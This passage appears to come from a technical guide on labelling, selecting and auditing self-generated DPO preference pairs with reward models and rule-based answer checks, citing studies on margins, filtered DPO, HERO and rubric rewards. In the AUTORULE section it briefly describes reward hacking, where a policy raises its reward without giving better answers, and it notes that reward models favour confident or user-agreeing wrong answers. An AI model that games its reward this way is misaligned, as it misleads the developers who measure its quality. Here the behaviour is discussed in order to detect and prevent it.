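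The odds of acceptance are the accepted share divided by the rejected share, and the odds ratio is the odds for the policy's errors divided by the odds for the other models' errors. B also accepts the policy's errors somewhat more often than the other models' errors, so the policy's errors are probably harder to spot. Dividing A's odds ratio of 2.17 by B's 1.36 gives 1.60, which measures A's extra tendency to accept the policy's errors.

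A small audit can't establish a difference of this size. With 200 answers for each percentage, treated as separate samples, the 95% interval for the ratio of 1.60 runs from 0.87 to 2.96, which includes 1, meaning no difference. With 500 answers for each, it runs from 1.08 to 2.36, which excludes 1.

*Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of questions about medical images, extends this comparison to many models at once. Its regression predicts whether a model accepts a wrong answer, with separate terms for how lenient each checking model is, how convincing each model's errors are, and how datasets and questions differ. A final term estimates how much the odds of acceptance change when a model checks its own error. A developer testing reward models could replace that term with one for whether the reward model and the policy share a base model.

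*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) separates cases in which a model checks its own answers, answers from other models in its family, and answers from models in other families. This grouping would suit such a test. If models accept wrong answers more often from closer relatives after these adjustments, shared ancestry is a likely cause.

The audit should also count habitual errors separately. With 15 or more samples per prompt, the developer can mark a wrong result as habitual if it appears in, say, at least half of them, then compare how often the reward model accepts habitual errors and other errors. In the opening example, these rates would be 60% and 10%.

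The test needs repeating for each policy. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (2026) examined agents that check and repair their own plans. With Mistral-7B, the main problem was a false-accept rate of about 0.71. With Llama-3-8B, the method for estimating error rates gave a roughly correct false-accept rate but underestimated the false-reject rate by about 0.53. Rescoring an answer with the same reward model doesn't help, because a deterministic scorer returns the same result each time.

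Switching to a reward model from a different family doesn't have to make the labels worse. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* found that replacing a Llama 3 base with the best alternative of similar size improved results by 3% to 14%. But comparing two reward models won't reveal biases that reward models generally share. All five that Fein and colleagues tested preferred wrong answers stated directly to the same wrong answers with an expression of uncertainty. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the models sided with the user on 24% to 63% of the questions they otherwise got right. Any of them would probably score a policy too highly if it tended to sound certain or agree with users.

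### Likelihood and disagreements with a rule

The next test checks whether the reward model gives higher scores to answers that are more typical of the policy. The likelihood measure from Fein and colleagues can measure how typical each answer is, with the policy as model m and several unrelated models as the panel. Within each prompt, the developer should calculate the correlation between this measure and the reward model's scores separately for correct and wrong answers.

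Unless correct and wrong answers are analyzed separately, a good reward model could look biased. Suppose the policy's correct answers all score about 3 and have a typicality near 0.1, while its wrong answers all score about 0 and have a typicality near −0.1. The correlation over all answers is strongly positive, even if typicality has no effect on the score within either group. A positive correlation among the wrong answers alone is more worrying, because it means the reward model tends to give higher scores to mistakes that are more typical of the policy. Length can still distort this result, so it helps to compare answers of similar length.

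When prompts have reference answers, a rule provides another check with little extra work. The developer lists the answers that the reward model accepts and the rule rejects, then groups them by final result. Some will be correct answers in an unusual notation, such as "sixty-nine". In the opening example, 80% of the actual errors on this list would be habitual, although habitual errors make up only 40% of all wrong answers. This difference is easy to see in a list of a hundred cases.

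Reading the list of accepted errors also shows what the shared bias is, which a correlation cannot. A developer who finds that most of these errors come from adding instead of subtracting can write a specific check for that mistake. But the method covers only prompts with a usable rule, and a reward model that is unbiased in mathematics may still share the policy's biases when it scores advice or essays.

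### Bias in rules

Rules can also favour the policy's habits. A developer who writes an answer checker while reading the policy's output will naturally cover the policy's notation. The checker may then reject correct answers in other notations, and DPO would train the policy further towards its existing format. Testing the checker on correct answers from several other models would reveal this bias.

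The reference answers may contain the same errors as the policy's answers. If a related model wrote them and makes the same mistake as the policy, exact matching will always label that mistake as correct. Malik and colleagues faced this risk with the mathematics questions in RewardBench 2, where they used a majority vote among language model answers to propose the correct result. They then checked every item by hand because even leading models were unreliable at this task.

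The order of the criteria also reflects the author's values, as in the legal rule that ranked a wrong attempt above a refusal. Such a choice becomes a shared bias if the policy already tends to guess.

Many written rules need a language model to decide whether they apply. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested whether precise criteria stop a model acting as judge from favouring its own answers. They used instruction-following and coding tasks whose criteria a program can check, so they knew which answers had failed. Some judges were more than 50% more likely to mark a failed criterion as met when the answer was their own. Using several judges reduced the bias but did not remove it. On medical conversations with more subjective criteria, self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points.

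A checklist doesn't make the policy a neutral judge of its own answers. Symbolic Preference Labeling has a related weakness, because its rules depend on attributes that a language model assigns. A program should check every criterion it can. For the rest, the matched-error test works as well on a judge with written criteria as on a reward model.

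## Deciding which pairs to keep and judging the finished dataset

Labelling usually produces more pairs than a developer needs. Some pairs mark the worse response as preferred, and others teach only a preference for certain wording. The developer tries to keep the useful pairs without having gold labels for most of the dataset.

### Selection criteria

| Criterion | Keep the pair if |
|---|---|
| Minimum quality | $r(x, y_w) \ge q$ |
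| Minimum or maximum margin | $r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l) \ge m_{\min}$, or $\le m_{\max}$ |
| Small implicit reward gap | $\beta\,[h(y_w) - h(y_l)] \le g_{\max}$ |
| Limit on reuse | $n(y_w) \le K$ and $n(y_l) \le K$ |

Here r is the reward model's score, h is the log-ratio from the DPO loss, and n(y) is the number of pairs that contain answer y. The developer sets q, K, and the limits on the margin and gap.

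Setting a minimum quality score keeps poor answers from being used as the chosen answer in a pair. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) set this minimum by percentile when they merged five public preference datasets in *When Data Is the Algorithm*. They dropped the lowest-scoring quarter of chosen answers from four of the datasets and the lowest-scoring 80% from the fifth, which contained only code and would otherwise have taken up too much of the mixture. Setting the minimum separately for each dataset partly avoids the problem of comparing scores across prompts.

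A minimum margin removes pairs whose order is doubtful. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a margin of 0.5 implies a 62% chance that the label is right and a margin of 2 implies 88%, if the reward model's confidence is accurate. With the scores given earlier for the pencil question, a minimum margin of 2 keeps 11 of the 28 pairs. Nine of them rank a correct answer above a wrong one, and the other two rank F, the long, confident wrong answer, above another wrong answer. This threshold removes all five reversed pairs but also removes one correctly ordered pair. A maximum margin of 2 would keep all five reversed pairs and only one of the ten correctly ordered ones. No margin threshold corrects F's inflated score, and the pair that ranks F above H has the largest margin of all.

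The implicit reward gap measures how strongly a language model already prefers the chosen answer over the rejected one. The DPO loss is a function of this gap, so training on a pair with a large positive gap changes the model little. Before training, the gap is zero for every pair, so the developer has to compute it some other way.

The limit on reuse matters most when a prompt has few accepted or few rejected answers. If an answer check accepts 29 of 30 answers and wrongly rejects the last one, that mislabelled answer appears in 29 pairs when every possible pair is formed, but in only two with K = 2. The limit also stops a few prompts from dominating the dataset. The pencil question yields 15 correctly labelled pairs with no limit, six with K = 2 and three with K = 1.

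### Evidence for large and small margins

Some studies recommend keeping pairs with a large margin between the two answers, others recommend a small margin, and Pan and colleagues cite two studies that favour a moderate one.

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, argue that the two camps are measuring different gaps. One camp wants a large margin in the reward model's scores, and the other wants a small implicit gap. In the derivation of DPO, the two gaps are equal once training reaches its optimum, so the difference between them shows how far the policy still has to go on a pair. The researchers call this difference the alignment potential:

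$$M_{AP} = \lvert r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\rvert - \lvert \hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\rvert,$$

where r̂ is the policy's implicit reward. To avoid the problem of zero gaps before training, they take r̂ from SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference model. It multiplies β by the average log-probability per token of the answer.

The absolute value around the second term lowers the score of pairs on which the reward model and the policy disagree. In one example, the reward model scored a wrong answer 6.2 points above the correct one, while the policy favoured the correct one by 5.5. Without the absolute value, this mislabelled pair would score 11.7, nearly seven times the dataset's average, and would be among the first selected. With it, the pair scores 0.7, below the average of about 1.3. GPT-4's judgements also matched the labels more often when the researchers used the absolute value to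 select pairs.

They tested the measure on about 60,000 pairs of answers that language models had written to the prompts in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. A reward model called ArmoRM had labelled the pairs. For the two policies, training on the 40% of pairs with the highest alignment potential beat training on a random 40% by 2.5 and 6.2 points on AlpacaEval 2, and by 4.7 and 7.1 points on Arena-Hard. Selecting by either gap alone also helped, but less.

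These runs mainly used SimPO. A further experiment used self-generated pairs and shows that the training method matters. The policy, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, started with 10,000 pairs and then received 10,000 more. The table gives the model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

| Pairs added | Trained with DPO | Trained with SimPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8 | 28.5 |
| Unselected, from other UltraFeedback prompts | 42.7 | 35.8 |
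| Largest reward margin, from rewritten prompts | 40.0 | 41.1 |
| Highest alignment potential, from rewritten prompts | 42.8 | 43.8 |

Selecting pairs clearly improved results with SimPO. With DPO, training on the pairs with the highest alignment potential worked no better than training on unselected pairs, and training on the pairs with the largest margins worked worse. The prompts also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of selection.

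*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* argues for selecting pairs with small gaps, and its method keeps the 10% with the smallest. The gaps are computed with a separate Llama 3 model that has already been through preference training, using its own earlier version as the reference model. The argument is based on how the DPO update weights each pair. A pair with an implicit gap of g gets a weight of σ(−g), which is 0.5 when the gap is zero and shrinks towards zero as the gap grows.

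An 8-billion-parameter policy scored 17.9 to 20.6 on AlpacaEval 2 after DPO on the selected tenth of each of four datasets, 0.9 to 1.3 points more than with a random tenth. The full datasets gave 17.8 to 18.7, and on one dataset the random tenth also beat the full set. Much of the saving therefore comes from using less data, however it is chosen. The selection also hurt accuracy when the researchers trained reward models instead of policies. On one dataset, accuracy on reasoning pairs was 61% with the selected tenth and 84% with the full set.

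The method ranks pairs by the signed value of their gap, most negative first. A negative gap means the selecting model prefers the rejected answer. If that model disagrees with more than a tenth of the labels, every selected pair has a negative gap. Some of these pairs will be difficult but correctly labelled, and others will be labelling errors. Alignment potential, by contrast, gives a low rank to the pairs whose labels the policy disagrees with most strongly.

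### Quality of the chosen answer

Pairing the best answer with the worst widens the margin but also improves the chosen answer, which complicates both arguments. Pan and colleagues separated the two effects when training an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model with DPO. They scored several answers to each UltraFeedback prompt with a Skywork reward model and built datasets that differed in the chosen answers, the margin or both.

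| Change to the dataset | Gain on AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|
| Better chosen answers, similar margin | 7.1 and 8.7 |
| Larger margin, with somewhat better chosen answers | 3.0 and 4.6 |
| Larger margin, identical chosen answers | 0.8 and 1.4 |

The last row is the cleanest test of the margin. When the chosen answers were identical, the larger margin brought no gain on grade-school mathematics. In another comparison, the rejected answer was always the worst one, and improving the chosen answer from the second-lowest of five quality levels to the highest raised the AlpacaEval score from 25.8 to 36.5. When the chosen answer was always the best one, changing the rejected answer moved the score only between 33.6 and 36.5.

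They explain this with a derivation for a special case. If the chosen answers stay fixed, the policy keeps generating new rejected ones, and β is small, the DPO gradient is close to that of supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers, plus a penalty for drifting. In a test of this prediction, plain fine-tuning on the chosen answers scored 35.8 and this form of DPO scored 37.6.

However, the chosen answers in these datasets mostly came from other models, some of them stronger than the policy, so imitating them could teach it something new. A policy has less to learn from imitating answers it wrote itself. Geng and colleagues' Llama model improved from training on its own answers only when DPO contrasted them with a weaker model's. The contrast between the two answers may therefore matter more for self-generated pairs than the experiments with other models' answers suggest.

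### What could reconcile the results

Four made-up pairs show how far the methods can agree.

| Pair | Reward margin | Implicit gap | Alignment potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear difference, not yet learned | 4.0 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Clear difference, already learned | 4.0 | 3.8 | 0.2 |
| Nearly tied | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Policy disagrees with the label | 4.0 | −3.5 | 0.5 |

A large reward margin is a sign that the label is reliable, and a small implicit gap is a sign that the policy has something to learn. The pair with a clear difference that the policy hasn't learned has both. The methods differ on the pair where the policy disagrees with the label. Ranking by signed gap puts it first, while alignment potential puts it far behind the unlearned pair. The better choice depends on whether the label or the policy is right more often when they disagree. A developer can find out by checking a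 few dozen such pairs by hand.

The amount of data left after selection also affects results. Djuhera and colleagues filtered the public dataset HelpSteer3 in two ways and trained two policies on each version. Keeping only the 40% of pairs with the largest reward margins lowered both policies' scores on both groups of tests by 0.2 to 1.5 points. Keeping every pair whose chosen answer scored higher than the rejected one raised test scores by 0.3 to 0.5 points. The pairs with the largest margins probably had reliable labels, so the loss more likely came from fewer pairs or a narrower range of prompts. That would fit Geng and colleagues' finding that widening the quality gap stopped helping beyond a certain point.

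For self-generated pairs labelled by a reward model, the evidence supports dropping near-ties and pairs whose chosen answer is very weak, then keeping most of the rest rather than only those with the largest margins.

### Rules give no graded margin

An answer check gives each answer a 1 or a 0, so every pair it labels has a margin of 1. A threshold on the margin keeps all of these pairs or none. Studies of large and small reward margins therefore can't guide the choice among pairs labeled only by a rule, unless the rule produces a finer score, such as the share of tests a program passes.

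The policy's own probabilities can still rank such pairs. *G-Zero* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this with a provenance rule. One model writes a question and a hint, and the policy answers the question once with the hint and once without. The rule labels the answer written with the hint as chosen. The researchers then measure how much the hint changes the probability of the answer written without it:

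$$\delta = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\log \pi(a_t \mid q, a_{<t}) - \log \pi(a_t \mid q, h, a_{<t})\big],$$

where q is the question, h is the hint and a₁ to a_T are the tokens of that answer. If its average log-probability per token is −0.50 without the hint and −0.56 with it, δ is 0.06.

They keep the half of the pairs with the lowest δ, because a very large shift may mean that the hint gave away the solution. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 34.0 across seven measures before training. Training on the lower half raised the average to 35.0, compared with 34.0 for the upper half, 34.4 for the middle 60% and 34.7 for all the pairs. These differences are too small to establish that the lower half is best.

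When a rule supplied the label, a strongly negative implicit gap means either that the policy is confident in a wrong answer, which makes the pair worth training on, or that the checker rejected a correct one. Reading the most negative pairs is a quick way to find notations that the checker mishandles.

### Filtered DPO

A fixed quality floor becomes outdated as the policy improves. Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues (2024), in *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization*, replace it with a comparison to the current policy. At the start of each pass through the data, the policy writes a new answer ŷ to every prompt, and a reward model scores it. The method permanently drops the pair if

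$$r(x, \hat y) > r(x, y_w).$$

The reasoning is that a poor chosen answer does more harm than a good rejected one. Making a poor answer more likely takes probability away from all the good answers, while making one good answer less likely still leaves the policy with many others.

This can remove many self-generated pairs. If the chosen answer was the best of N samples and the policy hasn't changed, a new sample outscores it with probability 1/(N + 1). After k passes, the expected share of surviving pairs is N/(N + k). Ten passes would leave 62% of pairs if the chosen answers were the best of 16 samples, but only 17% if they were the better of two. More pairs are lost once the policy improves.

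Morimura and colleagues built a dataset with equal parts of both kinds of pair, using answers from the policy's starting version. A 1.4-billion-parameter policy did about as well after filtered DPO on this mixture as after plain DPO on best-of-16 pairs alone. They allowed filtered DPO up to twice as many passes, but gave plain DPO enough for training to converge. They also tried dropping a pair only if the new answer won by a set margin. Having no margin worked best, and larger margins generally made the results worse.

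In a more realistic test with public dialogue data, a quarter of the answers came from the original dataset and the rest from the policy's starting version. GPT-4o compared the trained policies' answers with the starting version's. On requests for help, plain DPO won 54% of comparisons and filtered DPO won 63%. On the harmlessness data, they won 89% and 94%. The largest policy had only 2.8 billion parameters, so the benefit for current models is uncertain.

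The method can still drop correct pairs when the reward model overlooks a mistake. Suppose the dataset contains the pair A over G, and the policy makes its habitual mistake in a new answer that resembles F. The flawed reward model gives F 4.1 points and A 3.6, so the method drops the pair even though it is correct.

### Value of size and tolerance to flipped labels

Some weaknesses show up only in the dataset as a whole. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) compared four public preference datasets by training reward models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters on them. They didn't train policies with DPO, so their numbers don't transfer directly, but a developer can repeat the measurements with DPO.

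The first is the marginal value of size. If A(n) is the result of training on n pairs, the gain per doubling between a subset of n₁ pairs and the full n₂ is

$$\frac{A(n_2) - A(n_1)}{\log_2(n_2/n_1)}.$$

A policy that scores 61 with 15,000 pairs and 62 with 60,000 gains half a point per doubling of the data. In the experiments, accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset rose with dataset size, by 2.4 to 4.7% per doubling for the dataset that gained most. On the general benchmark RewardBench, more data often didn't improve scores and sometimes lowered them. Ten thousand pairs from a safety dataset outperformed 140,000 from Anthropic's older helpfulness and harmlessness dataset. Shen and colleagues recommend that dataset publishers report the gain from using the full dataset instead of 10% to 25% of it.

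To measure tolerance to noise, they swapped the chosen and rejected answers in 30% of the pairs and trained again. The reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their original accuracy. That sounds robust, but guessing already gives 50%. A model that falls from 70% to 55% has kept 79% of its accuracy and lost three quarters of its advantage over guessing. A more informative measure is

$$\frac{A_{\text{flipped}} - 0.5}{A_{\text{original}} - 0.5}.$$

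Randomly flipping labels mostly makes a reward model less certain. If a fraction p of the labels is flipped, a true preference probability of s appears in the data as p + (1 − 2p)s. With 30% flipped, a 90% preference for an answer becomes 66%, so the same answer is still preferred. But high tolerance to random flips doesn't prove that the labels are good, because a dataset in which the longer answer always won would also tolerate them very well.

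### Similarity, length, coverage and diversity

Shen and colleagues also measured how alike the two answers in each pair were. They turned each answer into a vector u or v with a small language model and computed the cosine similarity,

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert},$$

which is 1 for vectors that point the same way. Training only on pairs with a similarity below 0.8 often helped the smallest reward model. For models with a billion parameters or more, it made little difference compared with a random sample of the same size. So a high similarity is no reason to discard a self-generated pair. A correct solution and a copy that adds 15 instead of subtracting it would look nearly identical by this measure, yet they differ exactly where the policy needs correcting.

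A gap in length is more worrying, because the policy can learn it instead of the intended lesson. If the chosen answer is longer in a share s of the pairs, guessing the label from length alone is right with probability max(s, 1 − s). This probability needs to be calculated separately for each type of pair. If attempts were always longer than refusals in Franzone and colleagues' legal data, the chosen answer would be longer in 64% of the pairs decided by behaviour, but length would predict the label perfectly within each type.

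Huang, Liu and colleagues discard a pair if the chosen answer is more than 2.5 times as long as the rejected one. They also compress each chosen answer with a standard program and discard it if the result is less than 15% of the original size, because text that shrinks this much is usually repetitive.

Coverage is the mix of prompts that remains. Djuhera and colleagues flag a task c as under-represented if

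$$\pi_{\text{after}}(c) < (1-\tau)\,\pi_{\text{before}}(c),$$

where π is the task's share of the data and τ is the relative loss that the developer will accept. Their first filtered mixture came mostly from TuluDPO, the largest of the five datasets. In their full breakdown by task, reasoning prompts made up 9.1% of TuluDPO but only 5.6% of the mixture. With τ = 0.2, the limit would be 7.3%, so reasoning would be flagged.

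A Llama policy trained on that mixture of 170,000 pairs averaged 54.2, barely above the 54.0 for all 273,000 pairs of TuluDPO. Adding 17,000 pairs on mathematics and code raised the score to 55.4. Adding another 3,000 pairs on reasoning and factual questions, some with less well-written prompts, raised it to 56.0. Scores for a Qwen policy followed the same pattern. The filter had removed pairs worth keeping, which an average reward score would not have revealed.

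Diversity also concerns the answers. One simple measure is the effective number of different mistakes,

$$\frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2},$$

where pᵢ is the share of rejected answers with wrong result i. For the pencil question, two of the three wrong answers are 99 and one is 84, which gives 1.8. A value near 1 on many prompts means that the policy keeps making one mistake. For prompts, Huang, Liu and colleagues group questions whose wording overlaps heavily and penalise each question in proportion to the size of its group.

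### An audit of five open datasets

Djuhera and colleagues applied the reward model FsfairX to five widely used public datasets: TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback, HelpSteer and Code-Preference-Pairs. In the first four, the chosen answer had the higher score in only 70% to 80% of pairs. The share was higher for Code-Preference-Pairs, whose makers deliberately inserted bugs into the rejected answers.

This doesn't mean that 20% to 30% of the labels are wrong, because the reward model makes mistakes too. If its error rate is f, its mistakes are unrelated to those in the labels, and it disagrees with a share d of the labels, the labels' error rate is

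$$e = \frac{d - f}{1 - 2f}.$$

For a disagreement of 25%, this gives 22% if the reward model is wrong 5% of the time, 14% if it is wrong 15% of the time, and zero if it is wrong 25% of the time. The researchers didn't check a sample by hand, so they can't tell from the audit which case applies.

FsfairX also wasn't fully independent of the datasets in the audit. Its developers had trained it partly on UltraFeedback, which was one of those datasets, and TuluDPO also includes UltraFeedback data, so FsfairX probably agreed more with the labels in both. A Skywork reward model gave a similar spread of margins on TuluDPO and ORPO, though with more extreme disagreements. The stronger evidence is that the final filtered mixture led to better results than TuluDPO for all eight policies in the study, on 14 tests that FsfairX doesn't grade.

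### Grading a dataset with its own filter

The problem is worse when the same reward model labels the pairs and then judges them. Suppose a reward model labels 1,000 self-generated pairs and gets 850 right. Three graders, each also 85% accurate on these pairs, then check the dataset.

| Grader | Labels it approves | Wrong labels it catches, out of 150 |
|---|---|---|
| The reward model that made the labels | 100% | 0 |
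| A close relative that repeats 80% of its mistakes | 94% | 30 |
| A reward model with unrelated mistakes | 75% | 128 |

The most useful grader gives the dataset the lowest score, and none of the three scores equals the true accuracy of 85%. A high approval rate may only show that the grader resembles the filter. A higher average margin may not mean better labels either, because dropping pairs with small margins always raises the average.

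Evaluation can also be circular. If the reward model that selected the pairs also scores the trained policy, the policy gets credit for learning that model's preferences. In the first experiments on filtered DPO, one reward model both labelled the pairs and graded the results, although a different one did the filtering. The later comparisons by GPT-4o are better evidence because they avoid this overlap.

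A short report can make such overlaps visible. The entries below describe an invented dataset.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Answers | Policy version 3, eight samples for each of 10,000 prompts |
| Labels | Answer check for mathematics; reward model R elsewhere (Llama base, trained on UltraFeedback) |
| Selection | Margin of at least 1, each answer in at most two pairs; 6,400 prompts left |
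| Coverage | Mathematics fell from 40% to 31% of prompts; other tasks listed separately |
| Length | Chosen answer longer in 58% of pairs; 71% for advice |
| Human check of 300 finished pairs | 246 correctly ordered, 12 reversed, 27 with two bad answers, 15 with two good ones |
| Outside grader | Reward model S (different base and training data); agrees with 78% of labels |
| Training result | Compared with a random selection of the same size, on tests that use neither R nor S |

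An estimated 4% of pairs are reversed, based on the human check (95% interval 2% to 7%). The check has to use pairs from the finished dataset, because the original filter's φ and ψ don't describe the pairs that remain after selection. Comparing the dataset with a random selection of equal size is just as important, because random selection did nearly as well as careful selection in several of the experiments above.

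## Combining the two filters and repeating the rounds

On the pencil question, the answer check wrongly rejects E, and the reward model wrongly ranks F first. A developer who has both filters can use each to correct some of the other's errors.

### A rule as a gate

With a gate, only answers that pass the rule can become the chosen answer, and the reward model ranks those that pass. A, B, C and D pass, and A has the highest score among them. F fails, so it can no longer be the chosen answer despite its score of 4.1.

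The rejected answer comes from E, F, G and H. The result depends on how the developer picks it.

| Rejected answer | Pair | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Any failed answer, at random | A over E, F, G or H | One time in four, training works against a correct answer |
| Failed answer with the lowest score | A over H | Correct label, but no lesson about adding the 15 |
| Failed answer with the highest score | A over F | Correct label, aimed at the mistake that the reward model overrates |

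The last option resembles the method of Tu and colleagues, but it tends to select correct answers that the check wrongly rejected, because a good reward model gives those answers high scores. For example, if the policy had not written F, the failed answer with the highest score would be E. The gate fixes the error with F but leaves E in the rejected pool.

### Scores within the pass and fail groups

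A gate produces no pair when all the answers pass or all fail. Online reinforcement learning has the same problem, because GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers with identical rewards. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, address it with a method called HERO. It rescales the reward model's scores separately among the answers that pass the rule and those that fail:

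$$\hat r = \begin{cases} -\alpha + 2\alpha\,u & \text{if the answer fails} \\ (1-\beta) + 2\beta\,u & \text{if it passes} \end{cases} \qquad u = \frac{s - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min}}.$$

Here s is the answer's score, and the minimum and maximum come from its own group. When α and β are both 0.05, failed answers get rewards from −0.05 to 0.05, and passing answers get rewards from 0.95 to 1.05.

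| Answer | Reward model score | Answer check | HERO reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.6 | pass | 1.05 |
| D | 2.8 | pass | 0.95 |
| F | 4.1 | fail | 0.05 |
| E | 2.2 | fail | 0.01 |
| H | −0.4 | fail | −0.05 |

F now ranks far below D, but E still gets almost nothing and stays below F. HERO also gives more weight to prompts whose scores vary more.

Tao and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on 2,000 mathematics problems, using a mathematics reward model, the Math-Verify checker or both. The table gives average accuracy on four tests whose answers are easy to check and two whose answers are hard to check.

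| Reward | Trained on easily checked problems: easy / hard tests | Trained on hard-to-check problems: easy / hard tests |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 48.2 / 47.1 | 48.2 / 47.1 |
| Reward model | 56.4 / 54.6 | 55.1 / 53.7 |
| Answer check | 58.3 / 57.1 | 47.4 / 54.2 |
| HERO | 62.0 / 66.3 | 56.8 / 56.5 |

HERO did best in every column and also had the best averages with a weaker 8-billion-parameter model. Using a reward model ten times larger made no consistent difference.

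A simple weighted sum of the two signals did much worse. Across three weightings, it scored 55.9 to 58.7 on the easy tests, in most cases no better than the answer check alone. Keeping the groups apart therefore seems to matter more than having both signals.

In HERO, ranking the failed answers helped more than ranking the passing ones, but ranking failed answers transfers poorly to DPO. F and H differ in reward by only 0.1, but plain DPO ignores the size of the difference, so a pair with F over H would count as much as one with A over H.

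### Recovering answers that the rule rejected

Reward-model scores could also be used to move E into the chosen pool, along with other high-scoring failures. A cut-off of 2 would admit E, which scores 2.2, but any cut-off that admits E also admits F.

A reward model that rechecks the answers a rule rejected is likely to often accept wrong answers along with correct ones. Tao and colleagues tested filters on 750 answers to problems that are hard to check. One version of Math-Verify accepted 68.4% of the correct answers and none of the wrong ones. The reward model, at a low cut-off, accepted 91.7% of the correct answers and 46.4% of the wrong ones. Their figures imply that about 51% of the answers were correct, so out of every 1,000 answers, the rule would reject 163 correct ones and 485 wrong ones. If the reward model's error rates are the same on these rejected answers, it would accept 149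 of the correct ones and 225 of the wrong ones. At the highest cut-off they tested, it would accept 102 correct and 88 wrong.

Leaving high-scoring failures out of both pools is safer. For the pencil question, this removes E and F and pairs A to D with G and H, which gives eight correctly labelled pairs. G still provides an example of adding the 15 without F. To recover E, a developer needs a second check that has access to the reference answer, such as the small LLM judge that Huang and colleagues added to Math-Verify.

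### Rules as extra reward terms

Some criteria are too loose to use as a pass/fail gate. For example, a developer may want concise answers without excluding every long one. In that case, the rule can raise or lower the answer's reward model score.

The size of the bonus for passing the answer check can change which response wins. With a bonus of 0.3 points, F still beats A by 4.1 to 3.9, but with a bonus of 1 point, A wins by 4.6 to 4.1. A bonus that is large enough for this prompt may be too small for another prompt whose scores are more spread out.

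Wang and Xiong (2025), in *AUTORULE*, used added rules in online training and had a language model write them. The method has four steps.

1. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning, explains why one answer is better than the other in each of 256 preference pairs.
2. The same model extracts general rules from each explanation, such as "avoid unsupported extrapolation".
3. It merges duplicates, which shrinks the list to 1% or 2% of its original size.
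4. During training, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model judges whether each answer satisfies each rule.

If an answer satisfies k of the K rules and the reward model gives it a score of s, its total reward is

$$s + 10\,\frac{k}{K} - 7.5,$$

minus the usual penalty for drifting from the starting policy.

Wang and Xiong trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model this way. On AlpacaEval 2, its length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 Turbo was 21.6%. The best run with the reward model alone reached 16.8%, after they tuned its settings to limit length. On test prompts from the training dataset, the improvement over the best baseline was only about one point.

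The rules themselves may not explain the larger gain. The judge counted a rule as satisfied only if the answer was also concise. When the researchers removed both this requirement and the rescaling of the rule reward, the win rate fell to 14.5%, below all the runs without rules.

Training also continued for a second pass through the data to check for reward hacking, in which the policy raises its reward without giving better answers. Two of the three GRPO runs without rules began to lose quality, while the run with rules did not. But the run with tuned length settings also kept its quality on prompts like those in training, and each check used only 128 prompts.

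### Human review of disagreements

With a cut-off of 2 for the reward model, the two filters agree on A, B, C, D, G and H and disagree on E and F. A person can correct both errors by reading only those two answers.

The earlier example of a rule with φ = 0.70 and ψ = 0.02 and a reward model with φ = 0.90 and ψ = 0.30 gives an idea of the savings. If half of 1,000 answers are correct and the filters' mistakes are unrelated, the verdicts are:

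| Verdicts | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 315 | 3 |
| Only the reward model accepts | 135 | 147 |
| Only the rule accepts | 35 | 7 |
| Both reject | 15 | 343 |

Using the rule alone leaves 160 errors. Reviewing the 324 answers on which the two filters disagree reduces that to 18. If 324 is too many to review, the 42 answers that only the rule accepts can go into the chosen pool without review, since five in six are correct. About half of the 282 that only the reward model accepts are correct, so these need review or should stay out of both pools.

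Reviewers should also read a small random sample of the agreements. If the filters share a bias, many more than 18 errors could remain, and none of them would appear among the disagreements.

### A complete recipe

*Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Hong et al., 2026) combines a gate, a score and limits on pair selection in a pipeline for questions about images. Each question has its own rubric, a list of criteria with reference answers. Essential criteria cover what a sound answer must contain, and additional criteria cover useful details. Each criterion has a weight from 1 to 3.

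The policy writes 32 answers to each question. A language model that can read images scores each answer 0, 0.5 or 1 on every criterion. It does this three times, and the method takes the median for each criterion. The answer's total score is the weighted sum of these medians. Five rules then select the pairs.

1. The chosen answer must get full credit on the essential criteria, with at most one partial credit. It must not repeat itself in a loop or mix languages.
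2. The rejected answer must fail at least one essential criterion or get only partial credit on at least two.
3. The chosen answer's total must exceed the rejected answer's by a minimum margin, set at 5 points in the tests of each rule.
4. Of the remaining pairs for a question, the four with the largest margins go into the dataset.
5. No answer may appear in more than two pairs.

Questions with no valid pair drop out. A rubric for the pencil question would make the correct result an essential criterion. F would then fail no matter how confident it sounded, and a judge that read "sixty-nine" as 69 would accept E.

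In their main comparison, Yu and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model with DPO on questions about diagrams, charts and science. Training on rubric-selected pairs raised its average accuracy from 81.1% to 82.7%, while training from the same starting point on pairs selected by final answer lowered it to 75.8%. The drop is surprising because Tu and colleagues improved their policies with answer checks in mathematics. The experiment doesn't isolate the cause, so it is weak evidence against answer checks in general.

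Tests on a broader private benchmark show how much each rule contributed.

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Policy before training | 59.5 |
| Full recipe | 61.0 |
| Without the essential criteria in rules 1 and 2 | 58.4 |
| Random pairs above the minimum margin | 60.8 |
| Smallest margins above the minimum | 60.0 |
| Without the limit on reuse | 59.3 |
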